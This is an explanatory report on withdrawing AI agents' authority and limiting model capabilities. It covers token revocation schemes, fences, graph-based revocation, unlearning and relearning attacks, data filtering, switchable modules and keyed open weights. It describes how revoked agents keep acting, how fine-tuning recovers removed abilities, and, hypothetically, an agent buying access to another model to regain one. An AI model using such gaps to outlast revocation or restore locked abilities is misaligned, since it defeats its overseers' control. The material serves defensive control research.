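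Under **renewal by heartbeat**, a credential soon expires unless a controller keeps renewing it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that this limits how long an agent keeps its authority after the controller crashes or loses contact. To withdraw that authority, the company only has to stop renewing the credential. But a fault in the renewal service would stop every agent that depends on it, including those doing nothing wrong.

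**A cap on uses** ends the authority after a set number of operations. The OpenID white paper favors such caps because expiry times work poorly for fast agents, and a cap limits the damage even if revocation comes late.

An agent's authority can also lapse when the evidence for its safety stops applying. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) counts a piece of evidence, such as a test report, only while it is both valid and applicable to the present state of the agent and its surroundings. A report on a trading agent may be genuine and recent, yet come from tests that assumed normal market conditions. When a severe disruption begins, the report is still valid but no longer applies. The agent might then lose its authority to trade alone, even though nobody has changed the agent or edited the policy. It might have to work with smaller limits,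 ask a person to approve each trade, or only make recommendations. If new evidence justifies it, the agent can regain authority, up to a ceiling that the principal has set.

This would suit the purchasing agent well when its developer updates the model. The company tested only the old version, so orders could require a person's approval until somebody has tested the new one. The difficulty is that somebody must first list the conditions each test depends on, and a monitor must detect when one of them changes. If a condition missing from the list changes, the agent keeps its full authority. Shajari tested the design only in a simulated trading system, and acknowledges that writing a requirement into the system does not protect anyone if nothing can reliably observe or enforce it.

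### How much an agent can do after withdrawal

When a credential expires after a set time, the number of calls an agent can still make after withdrawal is its call rate multiplied by the time for which services still accept the credential. An agent that makes 2 calls a second, with a token that services accept for another 300 seconds, can make 600 more calls. If the credential is instead limited by number of uses and has 60 left, the agent can make at most 60 more calls, however fast it runs.

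| How the authority ends | Assumed setting | Most calls after withdrawal, at 2 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 300 seconds left | 600 |
| Explicit revocation | News reaches the service in 5 seconds | 10 |
| Heartbeat | Credential lasts 30 seconds without renewal | 60 |
| Cap on uses | 60 uses left | 60 |
| Lapse of evidence | Depends on how fast the monitor detects the change and tells the service | Not fixed in advance |

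An expiry time is sometimes a tighter limit than a cap on calls. An agent that makes one call a minute would take an hour to reach a 60-call cap, but a 300-second token would stop it after five calls. A credential can carry both limits, and the exposure is then the smaller of v × T and n, where v is the agent's speed, T is the time left and n is the number of uses left. The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm, since twenty $500 orders would use up the whole budget before the agent reached its cap.

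*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) uses a simulation to compare four ways of withdrawing an agent's authority: a central service broadcasts the revocation, the agent checks at intervals whether its token is still good, the token expires, or the token runs out of uses. Parakhin works at Okta, which sells identity and access management software, and treats a token as a stored copy of a permission that may have gone out of date. Computer processors that keep copies of the same data have a similar problem when one of them changes the original, and the four ways of withdrawing authority correspond to four methods of updating those copies.

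The simulation runs in time steps called ticks and has three scenarios. In the banking scenario, an attacker has compromised a payment agent at the top of a chain of delegation. In the sales scenario, one very fast agent updates customer records. In the anomaly scenario, an agent suddenly speeds up, and a monitoring system detects the change and revokes its access. Parakhin ran every combination of method and scenario ten times, for a total of 120 runs.

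| | Banking | Sales records | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Speed | 50% chance of acting each tick | 100 operations a tick | 70% chance each tick, with a burst of 12 operations a tick from tick 50 |
| Network delay | 10 ticks | 5 ticks | 10 ticks |
| Revocation | Tick 100 | Tick 0 | Automatic, after the burst begins |
| Token life | 120 ticks | 60 ticks | 3,000 ticks |
| Interval between checks | 40 ticks | 23 ticks | 10 ticks |
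| Cap on uses | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| **Average unauthorized operations** | | | |
| Broadcast | 14.9 | 500 | 108 |
| Periodic check | 35.3 | 2,400 | 10.8 |
| Expiry | 29.9 | 6,000 | 2,950.8 |
| Cap on uses | 32.3 | 50 | 16.0 |

The sales scenario shows the largest contrast between the cap, which does not depend on speed, and the methods that do. The cap allowed 50 unauthorized operations, while expiry allowed 6,000, 120 times as many. But these figures follow from the settings, since 100 operations a tick for 60 ticks is 6,000, and all ten runs were identical. Parakhin's predicted figure for periodic checks matches the result of 2,400 only because the calculation uses a network delay of one tick. The scenario's stated delay of five ticks would give 2,800.

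In the anomaly scenario, the cap allowed 184 times fewer unauthorized operations than expiry did. This ratio reflects the chosen token life more than expiry itself. Tokens lasted 3,000 ticks but the simulation ran for only 300, so none expired and unauthorized operations accumulated until the run ended. A 60-tick token would have allowed far fewer.

No method did best in every scenario. With slow agents in the banking scenario, broadcasting did best, and the cap did slightly worse than expiry and varied much more between runs. The timing helped expiry there, since the 120-tick tokens had only 20 ticks left at revocation. In the anomaly scenario, periodic checks beat broadcasting by ten to one, because the agent's next check came soon after the revocation while the broadcast took ten ticks to arrive. The cap's main advantage is therefore that a company can know the worst case in advance without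 knowing how fast the agent will run. Parakhin recommends against time-limited credentials for any agent that performs more than about ten operations a second.

The guarantee applies to each credential separately, so three agents in a chain with 60 uses each could make 180 calls between them. Small caps also slow the work, because the agent needs a new credential each time it uses one up. If renewal takes as long as one operation, a cap of 50 adds 2% to the running time and a cap of 10 adds 10%. An attacker could save the remaining uses for the most damaging operations, a strategy the simulation did not test. No method of revocation removes information an agent has already read.

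### Why stopping an agent may not stop its work

All of these calculations assume that a service checks the agent's authority when an action takes effect. If the check happens earlier, an approved action may still go ahead after the authority has changed. Shajari imagines a trading agent that places an order in a queue under version 41 of its authority. Before the order goes out, the agent's trading limit falls, which creates version 42. If the program that empties the queue treats the order as already approved, the trade goes ahead under authority that no longer exists. If the program compares version numbers when sending the order, it rejects the order and can ask for a new decision.

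Zhu and Wang extend this problem to an agent whose work is spread across several services. Suppose the purchasing agent reserves 200 valves with a supplier and leaves a message in a queue that will confirm the purchase at midnight. In the afternoon, the company cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and ends its process, and receives confirmation of all three. The valves may still arrive, because each step closes only one route:

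- Cancelling a task is a request. Under MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, a service can acknowledge the request while the underlying work continues.
- Ending a process stops one program on one computer. The queue runs elsewhere and already has the message.
- Revoking a token stops new uses of that token. The agent may have used it earlier to obtain another credential, or to set up a job that never consults the token again.

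Ending everything connected with the task would be too drastic, because the program that handles the queue may also be confirming purchases for the maintenance department under separate authority that nobody has withdrawn.

### Cutting the root and fencing each service

Zhu and Wang's proposed protocol retires one grant of authority, called the root, and then determines whether anything can still happen under it. Each root has a numbered period called an epoch. Suppose the company's grant to the purchasing agent is in epoch 7. To withdraw it, the company makes a root cut, a permanent entry in a central ledger that retires epoch 7 and moves the root to epoch 8. From then on, nobody can use the old grant to issue a credential, appoint a helper or widen an existing permission.

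The cut does not stop work already under way, so every service where an action could take effect must also install a fence, a local rule to refuse anything that relies on epoch 7. Suppose the company makes the cut at 3:00:00 and the supplier installs its fence at 3:00:05. An order that arrives at 3:00:02 goes through, and the supplier must issue a receipt showing that it accepted the order before installing the fence. The supplier refuses an identical order that arrives at 3:00:06. The company may still have to pay for the earlier order or negotiate its return, because the protocol records completed actions but does not undo them.

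Messages between services need separate treatment. The queue could report that it is empty just after sending an order, and the supplier could report that it has no orders just before receiving it. Both reports would be true, and the order would still be on its way. The protocol therefore gives every such message a unique identifier and matches each one sent with a record that the other side accepted it, refused it or let it expire. A separate program examines all the evidence and returns one of three verdicts:

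- **Quiescent:** every service has its fence, every message has an outcome, and nothing further can take effect under the old authority.
- **Not quiescent:** there is proof of something still open, such as an unfinished job or a message in transit.
- **Indeterminate:** evidence is missing or contradictory, so nobody can tell.

Silence never changes a verdict from indeterminate to quiescent, however long the company waits. Many current systems in effect do the opposite if their operators treat an acknowledged cancellation as proof that the agent has stopped.

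Zhu and Wang prove that a quiescent verdict is never wrong, given nine assumptions. Two of these would be hard to satisfy outside one company's own systems. The list of services that the agent's work can reach must be complete, and each service must be able to install a fence and report truthfully what it accepted before the fence. An ordinary supplier's website offers neither a fence nor such a report. Seen from outside, a website with a pending order can look exactly like one without, so the verdict would stay indeterminate. The company could then install a fence at its own payment service, which would keep the money in the account but leave any dispute over the order unresolved.

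The experimental evidence is very limited. Zhu and Wang wrote 17 test cases, decided in advance what should happen in each, and ran them on a local system that contacted no real provider and used inert records as "orders". In the central comparison, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the controller tried to stop the action. The late action went through in both cases that used only cancellation and in the one case that used a root cut without a fence. It failed in both cases that used a cut and a fence, in one case where the system restarted, and in another where a program was working from an outdated copy of the ledger. The other ten cases tested matters such as missing evidence, open messages and repeated requests.

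All 17 came out as planned. A separately written second program agreed with every result and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified. This is reasonable evidence that the code follows the design. The central comparison used five runs and no outside service, so it cannot show how often late actions occur in real systems or whether real services could install the fences.

### Withdrawing one grant without cutting off a shared agent

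Suppose the purchasing and maintenance departments both let a price-checking agent read supplier quotes, and that agent passes some of them to a translation agent. If purchasing then withdraws its grant, a system that cuts off everything downstream would disable both agents, even though maintenance still needs and authorizes them.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat each grant as an arrow in a diagram that starts from trusted roots, such as the company. An agent is authorized if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a root. Write reach(G) for all the agents that some path reaches in diagram G. If the company withdraws grant e, the agents that should lose their authority are

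T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

meaning those that a path reached before the withdrawal and that none reaches afterwards. When purchasing withdraws, the path through maintenance still leads to the price checker and on to the translator, so T is empty and both keep working. If maintenance had never authorized the price checker, both would be in T.

When several grants are withdrawn at once, the system must calculate their combined effect. If purchasing and maintenance both withdraw their grants, the price checker and the translator have no path left and should lose their authority. A system that handled the two requests separately would cut off no agents, because each time it would find the other path intact. Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of two to four grants in randomly generated diagrams, and in about 21% of them the one-at-a-time method left at least one agent with authority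 it should have lost. This error would be especially harmful after a key is stolen, when a company would be likely to withdraw several grants together.

To test the rule on running software, Liu and colleagues built 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a common framework for connecting agents, and ran each 20 times. In 320 cases, they withdrew one grant from an agent that had another. VERA preserved the agent in all 320, while cutting off everything downstream preserved it in none. The perfect score overstates the strength of the evidence, because the rule defines success as keeping agents that have another path, and many of the 320 cases are repeats. The errors of the simpler methods are more informative. Across 1,960 withdrawals, cutting off everything downstream produced the right result 35.7% of the time. Limiting the cutoff to agents run by the same organization was right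 49.0% of the time, and it failed in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have affected an agent at another organization.

Shared agents also appear in ordinary software. Of 47 workflow diagrams that Liu and colleagues extracted from 28 outside applications, 31 contained an agent or step that two or more others could call. Most of these diagrams, however, contained loops, which the method would first have to separate into successive runs.

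VERA's rule fits only when either department's approval is enough. If company policy required both purchasing and maintenance to approve, one withdrawal should end the authority. VERA also does not specify how each service learns of a withdrawal. Meanwhile, the price checker may be partway through a job it began for purchasing, and maintenance's grant should not automatically let that job continue. Zhu and Wang allow it to continue only after a new authorization decision based on maintenance's current authority, and only if the job stays the same and has no wider effects than before. Otherwise, the job could keep using purchasing's withdrawn authority under maintenance's name.

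### How often organizations remove access

Many organizations lack much simpler controls. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports a 2026 survey in which 42% of IT and security leaders said their organizations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. The survey was by Delinea, which sells access-control software and benefits if companies think they have a problem. Some organizations remove access on a schedule, some leave credentials active until an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tools. Even a company that can revoke a credential immediately may need longer to end the agent's open session. The article gives no sample size, and the leaders were describing their own organizations, so the 42% is at best a rough indication.

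Of the organizations surveyed, 99.7% said they had a formal policy on the data that AI may access. About 51% check access against policy in real time. The last time an agent exceeded its scope, fewer than one in five noticed while it was happening, and respondents often said that noticing took a day or longer. An agent making 2 calls a second could make 172,800 calls in a day, before anyone had tried to withdraw its authority.

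## Removing or locking abilities inside the model

Revocation cuts an agent off from services but does not change its model. If the purchasing agent's model can write code that breaks into websites, it can still write that code after the company withdraws every token. A capability limit works on the model itself, so it applies whatever tools and credentials the agent holds. How long the limit lasts depends on how much of the ability stays in the weights and who can train the model further.

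### Refusing, forgetting and never having learned

Developers have four main methods, and they leave very different things behind.

| Method | What the developer does | What stays in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the finished model to decline certain requests | The ability, largely intact |
| Unlearning | Alters the finished model so that it does badly on chosen material | Often much of the knowledge, out of reach of ordinary prompts |
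| Data filtering | Takes the material out before training starts | Whatever the model can pick up from the remaining data |
| Separable module | Trains the ability into a part of the network that the developer can switch off | The ability, in a known place, until somebody deletes that part |

Refusal is the weakest of the four. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) groups it with filters on a model's output, because both leave the ability in the model. The purchasing agent's model might refuse to write code for breaking into a computer system when a stranger asks, then write it for someone who describes the job as a security test. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can also bring out the ability.

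Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from the model itself, but how thoroughly it does so is disputed. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "true forgetting" for cases where the model becomes equivalent to one that never saw the data. None of the families of methods in their survey, which runs to mid-2026, meets that standard. Some methods only stop the model from giving the answer to ordinary prompts. Others weaken its internal representation of the subject without erasing it.

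### How much comes back after unlearning

The usual test of unlearning is to try to undo it. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, unlearn a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They then retrained it on four fifths of the material and tested it on the other fifth. Because the retraining did not cover the tested facts, any score above 25%, the level expected from guessing, most likely came from knowledge that unlearning had failed to remove.

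| | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, a widely used method from 2024 | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues' most resistant variant | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With RMU, about 90% of the lost accuracy came back, which is no improvement on the recovery rates above 88% that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reported in 2024. RMU also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 65.1% to 52.8%. The most resistant variant kept that score at 64.7%, and only about 18% of the accuracy it had removed came back.

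Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by looking at where in the model each method makes its changes. While a model reads text, its internal activity at each word is a long list of numbers, and these numbers vary much more in some directions than in others. The high-variance directions carry broad matters such as common words and general topics, and the low-variance ones carry specific detail. Ordinary unlearning mostly alters the high-variance directions, which relearning restores first. In their simplified analysis, the share of a change that relearning reverses in one direction is roughly

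1 − exp(−c × σ² × T),

where σ² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If c × σ² × T is 3 for some direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change there. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same amount of training reverses only 3%.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) reach the same diagnosis in *RepSelect*, though not fully independently, because the most resistant variant above builds on a technique that Sondej and Yang published in 2025. In a simulated attack on Llama, 34% of the attacker's changes within the directions they analyzed fell in the 50 with the highest variance. Older unlearning methods made 33% to 41% of their changes in those same 50 directions. RepSelect made about 6% of its changes there, because it damps the high-variance directions before updating the weights.

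They tested RepSelect on three models and five kinds of content, from hazardous biology to a tendency to flatter users. After a relearning attack, it had lowered the probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods, with a median of 10. These multiples exaggerate the improvement, because every method had to stop once it disturbed the model's ordinary writing by a small fixed amount, and some of the older ones had achieved almost nothing by then. In absolute terms, though, RepSelect worked well on knowledge. Llama's probability of recalling the answer on hazardous biology was 1.7% after unlearning and at worst 3.3% after the attack. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked did no better than one who didn't.

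Tendencies proved harder to remove. On text about animal abuse, the reduction that survived relearning was about 13% per token (a token is a word or part of a word). Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, since 0.87⁵⁰ is about 0.001, so one exact 50-token answer becomes a thousand times less likely. But a model can word the same harmful advice in many ways, so the per-token figure is probably closer to what a user would notice. The attacks were also modest, using 250 to 447 examples each.

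Unlearning does even less to stop a model from learning something new. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a model that had never seen certain facts about 20 authors, applied four unlearning methods to a sample of those facts, and then trained the model on other facts about the same authors. After unlearning with RMU, this training raised the model's score for producing the new facts from 0.032 to 0.257. After another common method, the score rose from 0.112 to 0.326. They argue that unlearning changes what a model currently outputs, while later training depends on how strongly new examples can still change the weights. Their method tries to block those changes by moving parts of the network into a range where they barely respond to training.

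### Filtering the training data

If dangerous material is filtered out of a model's pretraining data, anyone who wants to restore the missing ability has to teach the model that material for the first time. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute than undoing safeguards added after training.

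Choosing what to filter out of the training data is difficult. Whether a document is harmful often depends on context, and a classifier may handle many of the internet's languages badly. Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). One likely reason is that knowledge of virology is concentrated in virology papers, while examples of flattery or deceit appear in all kinds of text.

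Filtering can be combined with active suppression, and a recent experiment measured what each contributes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of a training corpus and trained models on the rest. In the DETER version, one extra step after every 50 ordinary ones made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about 1 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), the results were:

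| Method | Medical text needed, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| The same, with RMU unlearning added afterwards | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical words | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression throughout training | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the number of tokens needed for recovery by about 20, and its advantage over filtering grew with the size of the model. Unlearning added little to a model that had already gone through filtering. Yet even the most tokens needed for recovery came to only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion originally used to train the model.

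These numbers probably understate how well the limits hold, because a model regains the ability to predict the text of medical papers more easily than it regains medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models to about 0.08% of the original training, and the suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones on medical questions. But by then the suppressed models had lost their advantage over the models trained with word-level filtering.

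### A separate module for each sensitive subject

Filtering is expensive when users need different abilities. A developer who wants one model for virologists, another for security engineers and a third for everyone else has to train all three from scratch. Roland and colleagues propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which let the developer get all three from a single training run.

Language models are stacks of layers, and each layer contains a block, called an MLP, that transforms the numbers passing through it. GRAM keeps one large MLP in each layer as the core and adds several small ones, the auxiliary modules, with one for each sensitive subject. The output of this part of the layer is

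h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the auxiliary modules. Each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off, and m₁ is always 1. If the core contributes 2.0 to one of the numbers in the list and the virology module contributes 0.5, the layer passes on 2.5 with the virology module on and 2.0 with it off.

During training, every batch of text has a label, which determines the parts of the network that run and the parts that learn from it:

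- On a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module both run. The virology module always learns from the batch. The core and the rest of the shared network learn from it only some of the time, which in the main experiment meant half.
- On a batch of general text, the core always runs and learns. In a fifth of these batches, one auxiliary module chosen at random joins in, so that the core works properly whether or not modules are on.
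- A module that is off during a batch has no effect on the output and learns nothing.

Knowledge specific to virology therefore collects mainly in the virology module. The operator can withhold it by setting that module's m to 0 in every layer. Intermediate values also work, so an operator could grant partial access.

### The compute ratio

To compare subjects and model sizes fairly, Roland and colleagues convert each model's error into an amount of training. The error, or loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and it falls ever more slowly as training goes on. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss on a subject along the way, and fit the curve

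L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^−α,

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted constants. Running the curve backwards gives the number of steps at which the ordinary model had any given loss. The compute ratio is

(steps at which the ordinary model had the altered model's loss) ÷ (steps at which it had its own final loss).

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.00 on virology papers, with α equal to 0.1 and s₀ equal to 0. An altered model ends with a loss of 2.10. The ordinary model reached 2.10 after 10,000 × (2.00 ÷ 2.10)¹⁰ steps, or about 6,100. The altered model's compute ratio is therefore 0.61, so its 5% higher loss corresponds to 39% less training.

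An ideal limit would score at least 1 on everything the user is allowed to have and 0 on everything else. No method gets near 0, because a model that has learned English from other sources can predict much of a virology paper, so a ratio of 0.61 does not mean that the model knows 61% of virology.

### What GRAM achieved

The first experiment used 2 million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues treated four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, as the abilities to control, and trained 26-million-parameter models. They applied MaxEnt, an unlearning method, to a finished model. The table gives average compute ratios over three training runs.

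| | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did as well as filtering, within the margin of error, with a fifth of the training compute. A little fine-tuning almost completely undid MaxEnt's removal. Given a story in which a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound, the GRAM model wrote about a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

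The removed topics still scored 0.77, partly because the core learns from some of the restricted stories. If it learns from none of them, the ratio falls to 0.69 on the removed topics, but it also falls to 0.88 on the kept topics. If it learns from all of them, the ratio reaches 0.89 on the removed topics and 1.04 on the kept ones. The developer therefore has to trade more complete removal against better performance on the kept topics.

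The second experiment was closer to real use, with an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 160 million tokens on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering in which abilities it kept and which it removed. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of MaxEnt.

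A simpler design did about equally well here. It trains a general model, then adds a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each subject. But GRAM kept its quality when several modules were on at once, whereas the adapters generally interfered with each other. This matters in practice because four modules that combine freely give 16 possible sets of abilities. GRAM also handled missing labels better. When half of the training data had no label, its ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Those methods have to treat an unlabeled virology paper as general text, so the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, much of what the model learns from such a paper seems to end up in the virology module, apparently because that module has already specialized.

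Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, while the ratios on general text and virology, the one subject kept, stayed high. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, except for an unusually high virology score at 5 billion, which the researchers attribute to a change in the training procedure. Each result at 2 billion and 5 billion comes from a single run.

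Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, partly because the simulated attacker had about half a million tokens for each removed subject regardless of model size. That was about a fifth of what the ordinary version of the smallest model had seen on the subject, but only about 0.2% for the largest, so the attack got relatively weaker as the models got bigger. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this adversary is limited, and that one with much more data or computing power should be able to recover part of the ability even from a filtered model.

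It is also unclear whether training a GRAM model to follow instructions, which every commercial model needs, would blur the separation. Some abilities may be too entangled to separate by any method. For example, a purchasing model that could not write code might well be worse at composing the structured tool calls it needs for every order.

### Different abilities for different users

A module that can be switched on or off lets one set of weights serve users with different permissions. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) add such modules to existing mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many small networks (experts) and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. They freeze the original model, add 16 private experts in each of two layers, and train only those. For each request, a trusted authorization record determines whether the router may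 choose from the private experts or from the original ones. Nothing the user types can change this, and if the record is missing or malformed, the private experts stay off.

The lock kept the private experts from running in all 96 cases where access should have been denied, across 64 scenarios that included prompts imitating administrators and requests with broken authorization records. By contrast, a LoRA adapter behind a similar switch was called 1,225 times after access had been denied. The lock's guarantee still depends on the surrounding software, since anyone who can alter the authorization record or the model's code can turn the private experts on.

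The benefit of unlocking the private experts was less consistent. On 75 tool-use problems from an outside test, the model solved 72.0% with the private experts and 50.7% without them. On 100 problems similar to its training data, the figures were 61% and 56%, and on a third test the private experts made practically no difference. The private experts are added to a model that keeps all its original abilities, so a company could use this design to reserve a new skill for some of its staff, but not to withhold something the base model can already do.

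Both GRAM and private experts need an operator who controls the switch. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing the weights while keeping some abilities locked. Its "tiered" models run as ordinary public models without a secret key, which specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the weights to form a second model with extra abilities. Earlier designs put a password in the prompt, but a small number of example answers was enough to unlock the abilities without it.

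In one test, a keyed model with 180 million parameters recalled all 400 invented facts it had learned in private training, and the public version recalled none. El Feghali and colleagues also report that the lock resists fine-tuning and the theft of part of the key. They used skills such as Spanish as stand-ins for dangerous abilities, because their models, the larger of which has 650 million parameters, are too small to have any. A stolen key would be a more serious problem than a stolen token, because anyone with the weights could use it on their own computer, where no service could refuse it.

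### Why restrictions add up and usefulness doesn't

If each user has a set of forbidden subjects, some users will be under several restrictions at once. An operator would like to test each restriction alone and then combine them freely. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) examined when that is safe in *Capability-Gated Language Models*. They fitted a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 84 dials, each with ten positions. Turning a dial down narrows what one part of one layer can compute. They then searched for three profiles, or settings of the dials, one each to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

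A user under two restrictions gets the lower setting of every dial. This can only reduce what the model can compute, so if the biology profile already blocks hazardous biology, adding the chemistry profile shouldn't unblock it. This assumes that a model never gets better at a subject when it can compute less, which is not strictly true. In 383 of 2,016 measurements with a single dial turned down, accuracy went up, by as much as 4.3 percentage points. Even so, the restrictions approximately held when profiles were combined. On questions that the search had not used, no combination undid more than 2.4 points of suppression, and none of those reversals was statistically significant.

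No formula can predict how much a combination of profiles will reduce a model's usefulness from the damage each does alone, because small losses can stay invisible until they add up. Suppose the model gets a history question right by a margin of 1.0, meaning that it scores the correct answer 1.0 higher than the best wrong one. The biology profile reduces this margin by 0.6, and so does the chemistry profile. Under either profile alone, the margin is 0.4 and the answer is still right, so a test finds no damage. Under both, the margin is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. If every history question were like this one, the model would get them all right under either profile and all wrong under both. Something similar happened when Vanagas and colleagues repeated the work on another model. No single profile changed its accuracy on unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered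 it by 17.1 points.

The security result covers several restrictions on one user, but it doesn't cover users who cooperate. A chemist barred from biology and a biologist barred from chemistry can ask each other's questions. Even if both are barred from the same subject, the operator has to check the combination of the most permissive settings that anyone in the group has for each dial. When Vanagas and colleagues combined their profiles this way, three of the four combinations were identical to the unrestricted model, because the profiles turned down different dials.

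The restrictions they combined were also very weak. On new questions, the biology profile lowered accuracy on hazardous biology by 3.8 points, from a starting level 40.1 points above guessing. The chemistry profile lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, from 22.8 above guessing, and the cybersecurity profile made the model slightly better at cybersecurity. The profiles appear to remove knowledge instead of hiding it, since a simple classifier trained to read the answers from the model's internal activity also lost accuracy. But users under these profiles could still get most of the hazardous knowledge from the model, and it is not yet known whether strong restrictions combine as well as these did.

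### Who can put an ability back

All these limits work best against a user who can only send prompts. The purchasing agent is in that position if its developer keeps the weights and sells only access to the model. Its $10,000, supplier database and rented processors do not help it switch on a module on the developer's servers, though it might pay for access to a different model that has the missing ability.

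These protections are weaker against a party that holds the weights. Vanagas and colleagues say that their dials do not withstand changes to the weights. With GRAM, whoever runs the model can turn a module back on at once, so a developer who publishes the weights would have to delete the restricted modules first. Even then, the new owner could train the missing ability back in. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, 2.09 million tokens, roughly the text of 20 long books, overcame the strongest suppression. Larger models and more dangerous subjects may need far more, but a party that has kept its processors and data has the means to do the retraining.

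The effect of removing an ability then depends heavily on how easy the relevant material is to find. Code is everywhere on the internet, so a company that runs an open model on its own processors could restore a deleted ability to write code without much trouble. An ability that relies on rare technical data would be harder to restore because the developer may hold one of the few collections, but the developer could still reverse its own restriction. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) presents this as an advantage, since a developer could add filtered material back fairly efficiently for legitimate uses, while doing so would still be expensive for an outsider. Researchers have done something similar in biology by fine-tuning a model called Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had left out, which improved some of its dual-use abilities.

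If a company or an agent keeps its data and processors, somebody also has to control what it trains with them. For example, a cloud provider could refuse to run training jobs on a restricted model, or the holder of a sensitive dataset could allow searches but no bulk copying. Both checks are outside the model and restrict how the owner may use resources it still owns.

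## Limits on spending and computing that leave title in place

US sanctions law restricts what many owners can do with their property without taking it from them. When the government adds a person to its main sanctions list, American banks must freeze, or "block", whatever that person holds with them. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, stresses that a freeze is not a seizure. The blocked person keeps title but needs OFAC's permission to withdraw the money or sell a blocked ship. A general license permits a type of transaction, such as some humanitarian work, for anyone who meets its conditions, while a specific license permits one applicant's transaction. Confiscation, by contrast, transfers ownership to the state, so no license can let the former owner use the property.

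In Hohfeld's terms, a freeze combines a duty with a disability. Under eCFR's *Global Terrorism Sanctions Regulations* (2003), an American who deals in blocked property breaks the law, and the transfer is void, so a buyer who pays for a blocked building gets no right to it. Other provisions preserve the property's value while denying its use. A bank must put frozen cash in an account that pays an ordinary rate of interest. It may not help the owner use the money as collateral or take it to settle a debt the owner owes the bank. Physical property is less protected, because the owner has to pay for its upkeep and may not use blocked funds to do so. OFAC can also have the property sold and the proceeds frozen in the owner's name, which leaves the owner with title to money instead of a building.

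OFAC's *What are U.S. persons obligated to do with property of a person* (2012) covers a lighter sanction, which applies to people listed under one executive order and does not block their property. Americans need permission to supply them with such property, and banks must reject wire transfers that involve the listed people's assets. A bank that rejects a transfer returns the money instead of holding it, as it would if it blocked the transfer. The $500 ceiling on the purchasing agent similarly rejects a purchase without freezing the money, so the company can spend it on something else.

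### Digital currency that stays in the wallet

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. A company can hold stablecoins without a bank, but *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) warns that this does not protect them from being frozen. Tether and Circle, the issuers of USDT and USDC, have each written a blacklist into their token's code. Once the issuer adds an address, the balance stays visible but every transfer fails, according to Spark's *Stablecoin Blacklisting*. A bank could disobey a freeze order, but a token's code enforces the blacklist automatically, so the holder can only ask the issuer to lift the freeze.

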